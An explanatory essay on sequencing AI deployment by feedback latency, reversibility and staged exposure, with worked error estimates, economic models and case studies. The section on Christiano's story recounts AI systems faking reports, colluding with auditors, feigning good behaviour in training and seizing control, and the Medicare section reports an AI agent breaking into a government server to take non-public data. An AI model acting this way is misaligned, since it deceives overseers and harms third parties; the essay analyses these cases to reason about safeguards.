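# Sequencing AI deployment to keep feedback short and errors reversible

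## What the proposal says and why it is made

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a lot of work that people used to do, such as writing software and answering customers. Anyone handing over such work has to decide which system to buy, and also when and how to make the change. A hospital can let an AI system book appointments this year and leave treatment decisions to doctors for another decade, or it can hand over both at once. It can start with one ward or all of them, and it can keep its booking clerks or let them go.

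Sequenced deployment is a proposal to make those choices by first handing AI systems the work in which mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo, then widening the handover in steps while keeping the means to take the work back. The aim is for events in the world to expose errors early, even when nobody can trust the reports and measurements that AI systems produce. That condition separates the proposal from ordinary prudence about new software. A company with reliable dashboards can use them to check how a new system is doing, but sequencing is for cases where the dashboards may make the system look better than it is.

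The proposal draws on technology policy, software engineering, economics and AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm), and has no single author. OpenAI's case for releasing its models iteratively is a related argument. Some of the proposal is older advice to governments. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott told planners to "take small steps" and to "favor reversibility", in a passage that Working Library's *Take small steps* reproduces. His reason was that planners should presume they cannot know the consequences of an intervention in advance.

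### Three rules and their vocabulary

1. The ordering rule: automate first where mistakes show quickly and people can undo them, and last where neither is true.
2. The staging rule: within any one area, expand in steps, and take each step only when the results of the previous one are in.
3. The undo rule: keep the ability to reverse what an AI system has done and to run the process without it.

An organization can follow one rule and ignore the others. For example, a bank might give an AI system 1% of its mortgage decisions in January, 5% in February and all of them by summer. This is a kind of staging, but defaults take years to appear, so the bank would learn almost nothing between steps.

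The mortgage case depends on feedback latency, the time between an AI system's action and when people can see its real outcome. A slow-feedback domain is one where outcomes show only after months or years. Choosing a pension fund is an example, because a saver can judge the choice properly only in old age. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that offer help unprompted, places many medical, educational and psychological services in this category and concludes that scores from offline tests cannot establish that anyone benefited. People who must decide sooner use a surrogate measure, one that is available quickly and stands in for the slow outcome, as when a school uses a mock exam in March to judge how its pupils will do in June.

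Reversibility is how fully people can undo an action's effects, how quickly, and with how much effort or expense. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring firms against the errors of AI agents (systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks), rates irreversibility on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, inserting a database record with a rollback option 0.20, sending an email 0.80, a committed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00. These are starting values, which users should adjust where backups or approval steps make an action easier or harder to undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, attack and defend software, ranks reversibility first among five criteria for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". This works only if someone notices the error in time. A company that keeps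 backups for thirty days can't use them to undo a bad deletion it discovers on day forty.

In staging, the quantity to watch is exposure, the share of cases, people or money that the AI system handles at a given time. A system that handles one case in ten has an exposure of 10%. In a staged rollout, people increase exposure in steps, each depending on results from the step before, much as a learner drives first in an empty car park, then in town with an instructor, then alone. The stated condition for moving to the next step is called a gate, and the learner's last gate is the driving test. Staging leaves room for learning by deploying, which means finding out about harms through real use rather than through testing or waiting. *Latency and Ordering Effects in Online Decisions* (2025) recommends many small, reversible steps with fast feedback where delay is the main source of loss, but conservative,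 heavily checked changes where more depends on the order in which things happen. In both cases, it calls for rollback plans and limits on how far a failure can spread.

Rollback restores a system or its data to an earlier state, as when a writer reopens yesterday's draft. Many actions have effects outside the system that rollback can't reverse. A compensating action is a new action that offsets one that can't be undone, as when a shop refunds a customer who bought sour milk. Someone also has to do the work while the AI system is out of use. Fallback capacity is the people, skills and equipment needed to run a process without that system, such as a pharmacist who can still fill prescriptions from paper when the computers are down.

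An organisation can have all of this and still be unable to change course. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control of the AI they use, sets out three requirements: a route for evidence of a problem to reach an authority, a reasoned response, and the practical powers to carry out that response. An advisory panel does not meet these requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts, even if the findings are good.

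### Christiano's story of the good reports

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), described the worry behind the rules in a 2021 short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective people train a system on matches what they want.

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and other AI systems finance them, relying on machine-made forecasts and audits. American defence planners want the boom to go at least as fast as China's. At first everybody can follow what is happening, but factory designs, investment arguments and war plans eventually become too complicated for people to assess, so they start judging them by results. Shareholders get their money, account balances rise, and cities survive the war games unharmed.

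Some of those results are false. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw his money. A factory colludes with its auditors on a quarterly report that shows strong results when there was no revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it. These are cases of indicator corruption, in which an accident or the AI system itself has distorted the measurements people use to judge the system.

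People catch the frauds, and their repairs work. They penalise a system when a fraud surfaces later, replace the original audit's figures with corrected ones, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The AI systems learn that a good early report is only an indicator of the real goal, which now also requires that nothing look suspicious the following year. But this still trains them to avoid bad reports, which they can do either by preventing trouble or by keeping it out of the reports.

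Meanwhile, the boom grows beyond anyone's understanding. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Machines build and install the sensors and most of the network that carries the data. Anyone who wants to know whether a plant makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system. Some AI auditors find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. People could still shut everything down, but good AI forecasts show that a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the means of detecting problems fail, and no report shows the failure. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

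Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected, and the outcome is worse; he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that real societies would do less well at the repairs, so widespread fraud and theft might set in much earlier. In the story, about three years pass between the world becoming noticeably strange and the start of runaway change. His own guess was three to thirty years, and he thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

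He drew no deployment schedule from any of this. Still, it is fairly easy to see where each rule would cut in.

The ordering rule applies at the start of the boom. Without it, profit and military fear would determine which work goes to AI systems first, and defence would go early, although nobody can see how the drones perform in a real war until there is one. The rule favours work that regularly ends in a real-world test. In the Ponzi scheme, the client's balance was a figure on a screen, which an AI system could fake, but the withdrawal was a real-world test, and it failed. Under the rule, defence procurement would come late, and so would factories that supply only other factories. An alternative is to build AI systems that judge well without feedback. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes this a condition for handing safety research and strategic decisions to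 them. Ordering is for the years in which nobody can yet tell whether a system meets that condition.

Staging would make expansion depend on whether the repairs work. In the story, people correct each fraud and keep building, so most of the economy is exposed before they know whether the corrections hold up in harder cases. Under staging, people would not build the next round of factories until they had established, without relying on the AI systems, what the last round was doing. A check that relied on the systems' reports would be useless, because these systems are best at producing good reports and would have passed every time.

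The undo rule matters when people could stop the machines but feel they would lose too much by doing so. A country that had kept engineers, plants and commanders able to work without AI could let the new factories sit idle, with tolerable losses, while experts work out what is going on. However, fallback capacity does not remove the pressure from a rival that carries on, which economists' models of technology races try to capture. Christiano also sketched a variant in which an AI system has some goal of its own and behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would only have to keep people from reclaiming the resources it controls, which it could do without corrupting any sensors, so it would attack the ability to undo.

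The rules come too late once machines have built all the sensors. People disagree about whether the rules would work even before then, because some alignment researchers expect the deadliest failures to be rare ones that a run of quick, good results would not reveal.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedies

Four decades earlier, the British scholar David Collingridge had described much the same problem for technology in general. He wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. They can seldom do both at once. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and by the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). His example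 was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. By the time they could see the damage, the car's design and use had become hard to change.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge thought it could be overcome. He considered better forecasting hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believed that people cannot prove a decision right and can only look for its errors, so he asked how to keep technologies changeable after they have spread. He preferred decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and inexpensively, the mistake does little harm while it lasts, and they can undo that harm quickly and inexpensively. This definition includes the proposal's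 short feedback latency, limited damage and high reversibility, but not its staged rollout.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. They list seven remedies from his book, four of which bear directly on sequencing.

Keeping options open means having several technologies to choose from, so that nobody depends on one, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, even though this sacrifices economies of scale. Making performance insensitive to error means choosing arrangements in which people find and fix a wrong decision so quickly, and with so little loss, that it hardly affects the final result. Collingridge's advice to favour controllable technologies covers more than correcting particular mistakes. Genus and Stirling take it to concern how effectively,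 cheaply and promptly the wider society can redirect a technology. Where nobody knows in advance what a remedy would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them.

The remaining remedy is to manage entrenchment, in which other technologies are built around one technology until changing it means changing them all. Collingridge studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and used long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs. AI already has some of these. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes physical infrastructure and supply chains that are difficult and expensive to change once they are in place. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle, because rivals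 who assume the same future race to reach it and stop examining alternatives.

Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge recommended more than monitoring and repair. In their reading, he wanted to judge an innovation by its present qualities, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, instead of by forecasts of its consequences, and to avoid decisions that cannot be made in increments. They also criticize him for not explaining how to determine who is affected by a technology or how those people could get a say against powerful incumbents, and they think his small steps are poorly suited to problems that need large, urgent change. The three rules also fail to address power. The staging rule, for example, depends on someone having the authority to keep a gate shut, but it does not establish who has that authority.

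Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is less troublesome in practice than it looks. New technologies often do harm by familiar routes, such as a known pollutant, and regulators who start late have tended to catch up. Parson counts this as success only where the natural systems affected do not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible loss in the meantime. He also places AI among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on how people choose to use them and are harder to understand and control. If he is right about AI, starting late and trying to catch up is a poor plan for regulating it.

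Croy's objection is more awkward for the proposal because it concerns the remedy itself. Corrigibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge ruled out that kind of prediction. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a programme for monitoring car exhaust. Croy would settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. Ordering deployments by latency and reversibility needs less foresight than he feared. A bank can put mortgages late in the queue just by knowing that defaults take years to appear, even if it can't tell which loans will fail. But to decide how much to spend on keeping its human loan officers in practice, it needs an estimate of how bad the mistakes could be.

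## How much harm is done before an error is corrected

Five numbers are enough for a first estimate of how many mistakes an AI system will make before anyone corrects them. People know or can guess four of these numbers before deployment.

### A rough count

Suppose a company processes a million payments a day, and an AI system gets one in a thousand wrong. V is the number of cases a day, and q is the chance of an error in any one case. The system's exposure, s, is the share of cases it handles. L is the feedback latency in days, and R is the number of days people need to reverse the errors once they have seen one. Of these numbers, only q is unknown in advance.

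No error can be found until the system has made one. The chance that it handles n cases without an error is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With q = 0.001, the company needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of at least one error, and it should expect three errors in that many cases. At full exposure the system handles 3,000 cases in under five minutes.

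After that the company has to wait. A wrong decision takes L days to show, and people need another R days to put things right. If the system keeps running all that time, it adds q·s·V errors a day. The number of errors made before correction is therefore about

3 + q·s·V·(L + R)

L and R depend on the work. If the system blocks a genuine payment, the customer complains within a day, and the company can release the money and fix the fault the day after, so L + R is about 2 days. If the system instead assigns payments to tax categories, nobody notices a wrong category until auditors go through the books a year later, and the corrections take about another month, which makes L + R about 400 days.

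| Share of cases handled by AI | Errors when L + R is 2 days | Errors when L + R is 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 2,000 | about 400,000 |
| 1% | about 23 | about 4,000 |

Even at 1% exposure, the tax work produces twice as many errors as the payment blocking does at full exposure. To get the tax errors down to 23, the company would have to give the system only 50 payments a day, and would then need 60 days just to reach the 3,000th case. Staging limits the harm in a slow-feedback domain but takes a long time, which is a good reason to start with the fast domains.

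A rarer fault takes longer to appear. If the system errs once in a million cases and handles 10,000 a day, it takes 300 days to reach a 95% chance that it has made even one error. Conversely, by the rule of three, after 90 days and 900,000 cases without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below one in 300,000. This hardly matters for small errors, since the estimate is only three to seven in total. The sceptics among alignment researchers worry about the case where any one of those errors could be a catastrophe, which would make even three too many.

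Including R in the count assumes that the system keeps running during repairs. If the company switches it off as soon as someone spots an error, errors stop accumulating after L days. In the payment-blocking example, that would cut the count from 2,000 to 1,000. But payments keep arriving, so the company can switch the system off only if it has fallback capacity, meaning someone else who can check them.

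The count also gives the same weight to an error that lasts a day as to one that lasts a year. If people repair everything at once at the end of the period, the average error lasts half of L + R. At full exposure, the blocked payments then add up to about 2,000 days of trouble (2,000 errors averaging one day), and the tax errors to about 80 million (400,000 errors averaging 200 days). A wait 200 times as long therefore produces a burden 40,000 times as large.

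### Harm that outlasts the correction

Let u be the fraction of harm that remains after people have done everything they can to undo it. The lasting harm is the number of errors times the average damage per error times u. If u is 1%, the two-day case at full exposure leaves permanent harm equivalent to 20 errors, and the 400-day case leaves the equivalent of 4,000. If an AI system deletes the only copy of a file, u is 1, and finding the error quickly only prevents further deletions. The insurance paper's irreversibility scores could supply starting values of u for other actions, but they rate how hard an action is to undo, which is only a proxy for the share of harm that remains.

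In practice u also tends to rise with the wait. If someone's wages go missing for two days, repaying them corrects the error, but after 400 days that person may have lost a flat, which repayment won't bring back. A long latency therefore lets errors pile up and also makes each one harder to repair.

Official investigations into large failures of automated systems let us check this arithmetic against real events. The three best-documented cases below involve conventional software rather than AI, but in each, people had handed decisions to the software and had to find out what was going wrong.

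### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to the exchanges, malfunctioned. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 stocks, sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in 74 others, and lost over $460 million.

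Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the original. Some code that did this had been unused since 2003 but was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made this code stop, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned on the old code. A technician left the new code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the programme opened, that server ran the old code and kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

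Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the programme it was written for did not open until 1 August, so nobody could see the code handle the programme's orders before then.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to the flow of orders, and the account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The main monitoring tool fell behind under the load and gave inaccurate reports.

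The staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

Knight had excellent feedback by the standards of most work, but its router made roughly 89,000 trades a minute, and the eventual loss works out at about $10 million for each minute it ran. For a system this fast, latency is better measured in cases than in days. A five-minute delay, trivial for a booking clerk, let through some 440,000 trades. The estimate also assumes a constant error rate, which understates the harm from a failure like this one. Seven servers made no mistakes while the eighth mishandled every order that triggered the old code, and an average error rate taken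 the week before would not have revealed the problem.

Most of the trades could not be undone. Exchanges could cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but only when the price was far enough from a reference price. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, refused to stretch those rules and saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistake across the market. Daily Maverick reported that the New York Stock Exchange announced it would cancel trades in six stocks where the price was at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight bore the losses on the rest. Cancelling a trade would have taken a profit away from whoever was on the other side of it. This is a common obstacle to reversal, because by the time people discover an error, somebody else may have a legitimate claim to its proceeds.

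### Robodebt's years of known error

Each error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, was fairly easy to reverse in principle, but it took years for anyone with the authority to do so. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

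Averaging goes wrong when someone's income is uneven. For example, a man might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose his job and correctly claim benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns him A$1,000 of income for every fortnight of the year, so he appears to have hidden income while on benefits and gets a debt notice.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million, or about A$2,000 each. A later government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

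The people who received the notices could object straight away, and many did. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began in 2015 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The problem was therefore common knowledge for nearly three of the scheme's almost five years. If the department raised debts at an even pace, it raised well over half of them in that time.

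In the estimate, that time counts toward R rather than L. Better measurements would have done little to shorten it, because the delay was in responding. The New Daily (2023) reported that the royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was legal. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful. People assessing how reversible a deployment is tend to ask whether the software allows a reversal. Robodebt suggests they should also ask who would have to admit a mistake, and how long that person could refuse to do so.

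The government eventually reversed much of the harm, but not all of it. In 2020 it settled a class action, which The New Daily puts at A$1.2 billion, and reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. Financial losses are among the easiest harms to reverse, but even here some of the harm was permanent. Victims told the commission of their fear as debt collectors contacted them, and Canberra Daily reports that people have linked the scheme to a number of suicides.

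### When the record is the evidence

The estimate so far assumes that people recognise every error whose outcome they see. Suppose instead that they recognise only a fraction p of these errors. They then need about 3/p errors, instead of 3, for a 95% chance of catching one. If p is 1%, that means 300 errors, which the payments system at full exposure would make in a little over seven hours. At high volume, then, ordinary carelessness among the checkers adds little delay, so long as they miss errors at random.

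If one cause hides every error, p is zero and 3/p is infinite, so adding cases doesn't help. The system makes 1,000 errors a day, or 365,000 a year, and none appear in the reports. Indicator corruption has this effect. Shortening L doesn't help either, because the indicator people check doesn't show the real outcome.

Something similar happened at the British Post Office. Most of its branches are run by self-employed sub-postmasters, and it had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from the branches. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible and used Horizon's data to prosecute them.

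Sub-postmasters got fast feedback when an unexplained shortfall appeared in their accounts. But the dispute was about whether any money was missing, and the software under suspicion produced those accounts. As long as the Post Office trusted them, it took each new shortfall as evidence that another sub-postmaster was dishonest or careless, and it could mistake a rise in shortfalls for a rise in theft. More errors therefore led it to prosecute more sub-postmasters without making it doubt the software.

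In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon Inquiry, spoke of a "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. Software faults and the conduct of senior staff together kept p near zero. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports his conclusion that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs in an early version of the system and had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". When managers vouched for the faulty system, the effect on anyone relying on its figures was much the same as in Christiano's story, where the auditors collude with the factory.

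More than two decades passed between the first complaints in the Post Office Horizon scandal and the inquiry's first volume of findings, according to Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025). More than 1,000 people were prosecuted and over 10,000 are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's summary (2025) says that some had to cover a small shortfall, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed. The inquiry raised the count of suicides that may be connected with the scandal from four to at least 13.

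The wait made part of the harm permanent. According to a passage of the report reproduced in The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025), a significant percentage of the postmasters who died after the inquiry began had not received the full redress to which they were entitled. Quashing a conviction or paying compensation after someone has died comes too late for that person.

The Post Office would have needed a check that didn't rely on Horizon to catch the fault early, and someone in authority willing to trust that check over the system. More frequent reports would have delivered the same false figures sooner.

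### Eighty-eight days in the Medicare case

Feedback on work done on computers can be slow even when everything is logged, as a 2026 incident involving an AI agent shows.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending as part of a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

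OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company began the search because its agents had hacked into another technology firm, Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed the agency responsible for Medicare at its address for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

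By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five more to confirm it, for a total of up to 88 days. The agency's own systems had missed the intrusion, and the government's investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The damage appears to have been slight. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. But a more harmful agent would have had the same 88 days to do damage. Even if an agent did something like this only once in a hundred million runs, a company that had completed billions of runs should expect at least 20 such incidents.

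The case is awkward for the ordering rule because it shows that one task can have several feedback latencies. Whoever asked about medical spending could read the answer within minutes or hours and discard it if it was poor, which makes desk research look like an ideal early candidate for automation. But the agent's work also affected a third party that had not asked for anything, did not know an agent was at work, and learned about it 12 weeks later. An organisation that sorts its work by the shortest latency will therefore automate some slow-feedback work early. It would do better to ask what else the system can affect while it works, and how long the people affected would take to notice.

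Part of the delay was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone of such a breach, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

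A reporting deadline could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail. It couldn't shorten the 54 days before the discovery, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and promised immediate notification in future and more monitoring while new models are in training. The Straits Times reported that the company was still reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any breach from that month would by then have gone unnoticed for more than ten months.

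## Whether to wait or to learn by deploying

An organisation that expects errors to stay hidden for months can also delay deployment until it knows more. Waiting helps only if the organisation can learn more without anyone using the system, and economists who have modelled the choice disagree about whether it can.

### What an irreversible step costs

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterwards. If people don't yet know how much they will value the wilderness, developing it now takes away their chance to act on what they learn later, a loss that a plain comparison of expected gains and losses misses. Claude Henry, a French economist, published on the same idea that year. The OECD, whose guidance on cost-benefit analysis credits both papers, calls the value of the information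 gained by delaying an irreversible step "quasi-option value". It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

Suppose an insurer is considering handing its claims to an AI system. Full adoption would gain it $10 million in each of two years, but there is a 30% chance that the system is harmful and would do $50 million of damage in the second year. The insurer will learn whether the system is harmful at the end of the first year.

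If the insurer can't reverse the change, waiting a year is worth more than adopting at once. Adopting at once is worth 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5, which is better than never adopting. But if the insurer waits a year and then adopts the system only if it is known to be safe, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Waiting is worth 7 only if the insurer can learn the truth without using the system. If only use can reveal it, an insurer that waits a year knows no more than it did before. Adopting then would gain 10 and cost 15 on average, so the insurer never adopts, and waiting is worth 0.

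The insurer can get around this with a pilot, in which it gives the system 10% of its claims, gains 1 in the first year, and expands if the system proves safe. If the system proves harmful, the insurer withdraws it, but only after it has done a tenth of the damage that full adoption would have caused. The pilot is therefore worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. If the insurer could adopt fully and still withdraw in time to prevent all the damage, it could expect 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.

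| Choice in the first year | Worth if the truth comes out anyway | Worth if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, no way back | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 7 | 0 |
| Pilot with 10% of claims | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Adopt fully, withdraw in time | 17 | 17 |

The pilot does slightly worse than waiting if the insurer would learn the truth without it, and much better if not. The insurer should therefore run the pilot unless it is at least 93% sure that it would learn the truth by waiting. Partial adoption also complicates the theory. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

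Reversibility matters more than any of this, since it raises the value of full adoption from 5 to 17. If the insurer could reverse everything that easily, running a pilot would be a mistake. The pilot would be worth only 8, because it would have no damage to limit and the insurer would miss most of a year's gains.

### Forty years to adopt, or sixty

The best-known argument for going slowly with AI extends this reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster does damage in every sector that has switched. Some of those sectors can go back to the old technology, but the others are stuck with the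 new one and its damage. The paper suggests schools as a possible example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Three numbers describe the danger. The current belief that a disaster will ever come is μ. If one is coming, λ is the chance that it arrives in any given year. The chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back is η. As long as no disaster arrives, μ falls according to

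dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The belief μ falls as years pass without news. If it starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, it drops to about 13% after ten such years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

A planner who wants the best result for society compares a year's gain from switching with the expected loss from being stuck. Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N, let ρ be the rate at which people discount the future, and let d be the sector's damage in a disaster as a multiple of its new output. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner switches a sector when

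Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain. The bracketed term is the loss to a stuck sector, which consists of all the future output it could have had from the old technology, plus all future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Sectors with low d meet the condition early, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption is gradual because the planner lets the safer sectors go first and becomes more confident about the rest as years pass without damage.

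In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The discount rate is 4%, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. With these numbers, the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched.

| Years | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
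|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

The slower-improving technology reaches every sector after about 43 years, and the faster-improving one after about 59. The faster one takes longer, even though it is worth more, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, in proportion to its output. With growth of 2.6%, a stuck sector's losses count for 71 times the first year's amount, and with growth of 3.8% they count for 500 times. Delay gives up only the gain from the years of waiting, which is small compared with the future output that the planner can still have.

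The result depends heavily on damage growing along with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) assumes a fixed amount of damage instead, faster growth speeds up adoption, and the whole process takes much less time. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Someone who fears that better models will make better cyberattacks has reason to accept the original assumption, but it is less convincing for a scheduling system whose worst failure would be a missed appointment even if it became more capable.

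The figures of forty or sixty years depend on the model's assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as a timetable. The growth rates come from a consulting forecast, and the 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The model also sets both technologies equal in year zero, so part of the delay arises because the new technology offers no gain at first. The model works only if the new technology's growth stays below the discount rate, which rules out the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect.

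The most useful number for sequencing is η, the chance of being stuck. If it falls from 50% to 5% and everything else in the slower example stays the same, adoption under the rule is complete in about 15 years instead of 43. By this reasoning, spending money to keep adoption reversible lets a society adopt AI sooner.

### Why one tax leaves the order wrong

Private firms count only the damage that falls on themselves, so they would switch earlier than the planner's rule allows, and perhaps in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. If the sectors that would do the most damage to others expect the least damage to themselves, they switch first, although the planner would have them switch last.

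A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector has its own rate. The right rate is the expected damage that the firm ignores, and it rises with η and with the gap between the damage to society and the damage to the firm. To set it, a regulator must know a great deal about each sector.

A single tax rate for all firms requires less knowledge but can't change the order in which they switch. It makes the technology equally more expensive for every firm, so those with the least to lose still switch first, only later. In the worst case, where the order firms would choose themselves is exactly the reverse of the right one, the best single tax keeps every firm from switching until some date and then lets them all switch at once.

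Acemoglu and Lensman propose leaving low-damage sectors free and banning the technology in all others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although most regulators use that term for a supervised trial. They prove that when firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, some version of this rule is always better than leaving firms alone, and they say adding a single tax is better still. They see the European Union's stricter duties for high-risk uses as a step toward such a rule.

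### When harms show only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns as much without using it as by using it. They say they assumed this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) used the term "independent learning" for information that arrives with time, whatever the developer does, and pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had also assumed this kind of learning.

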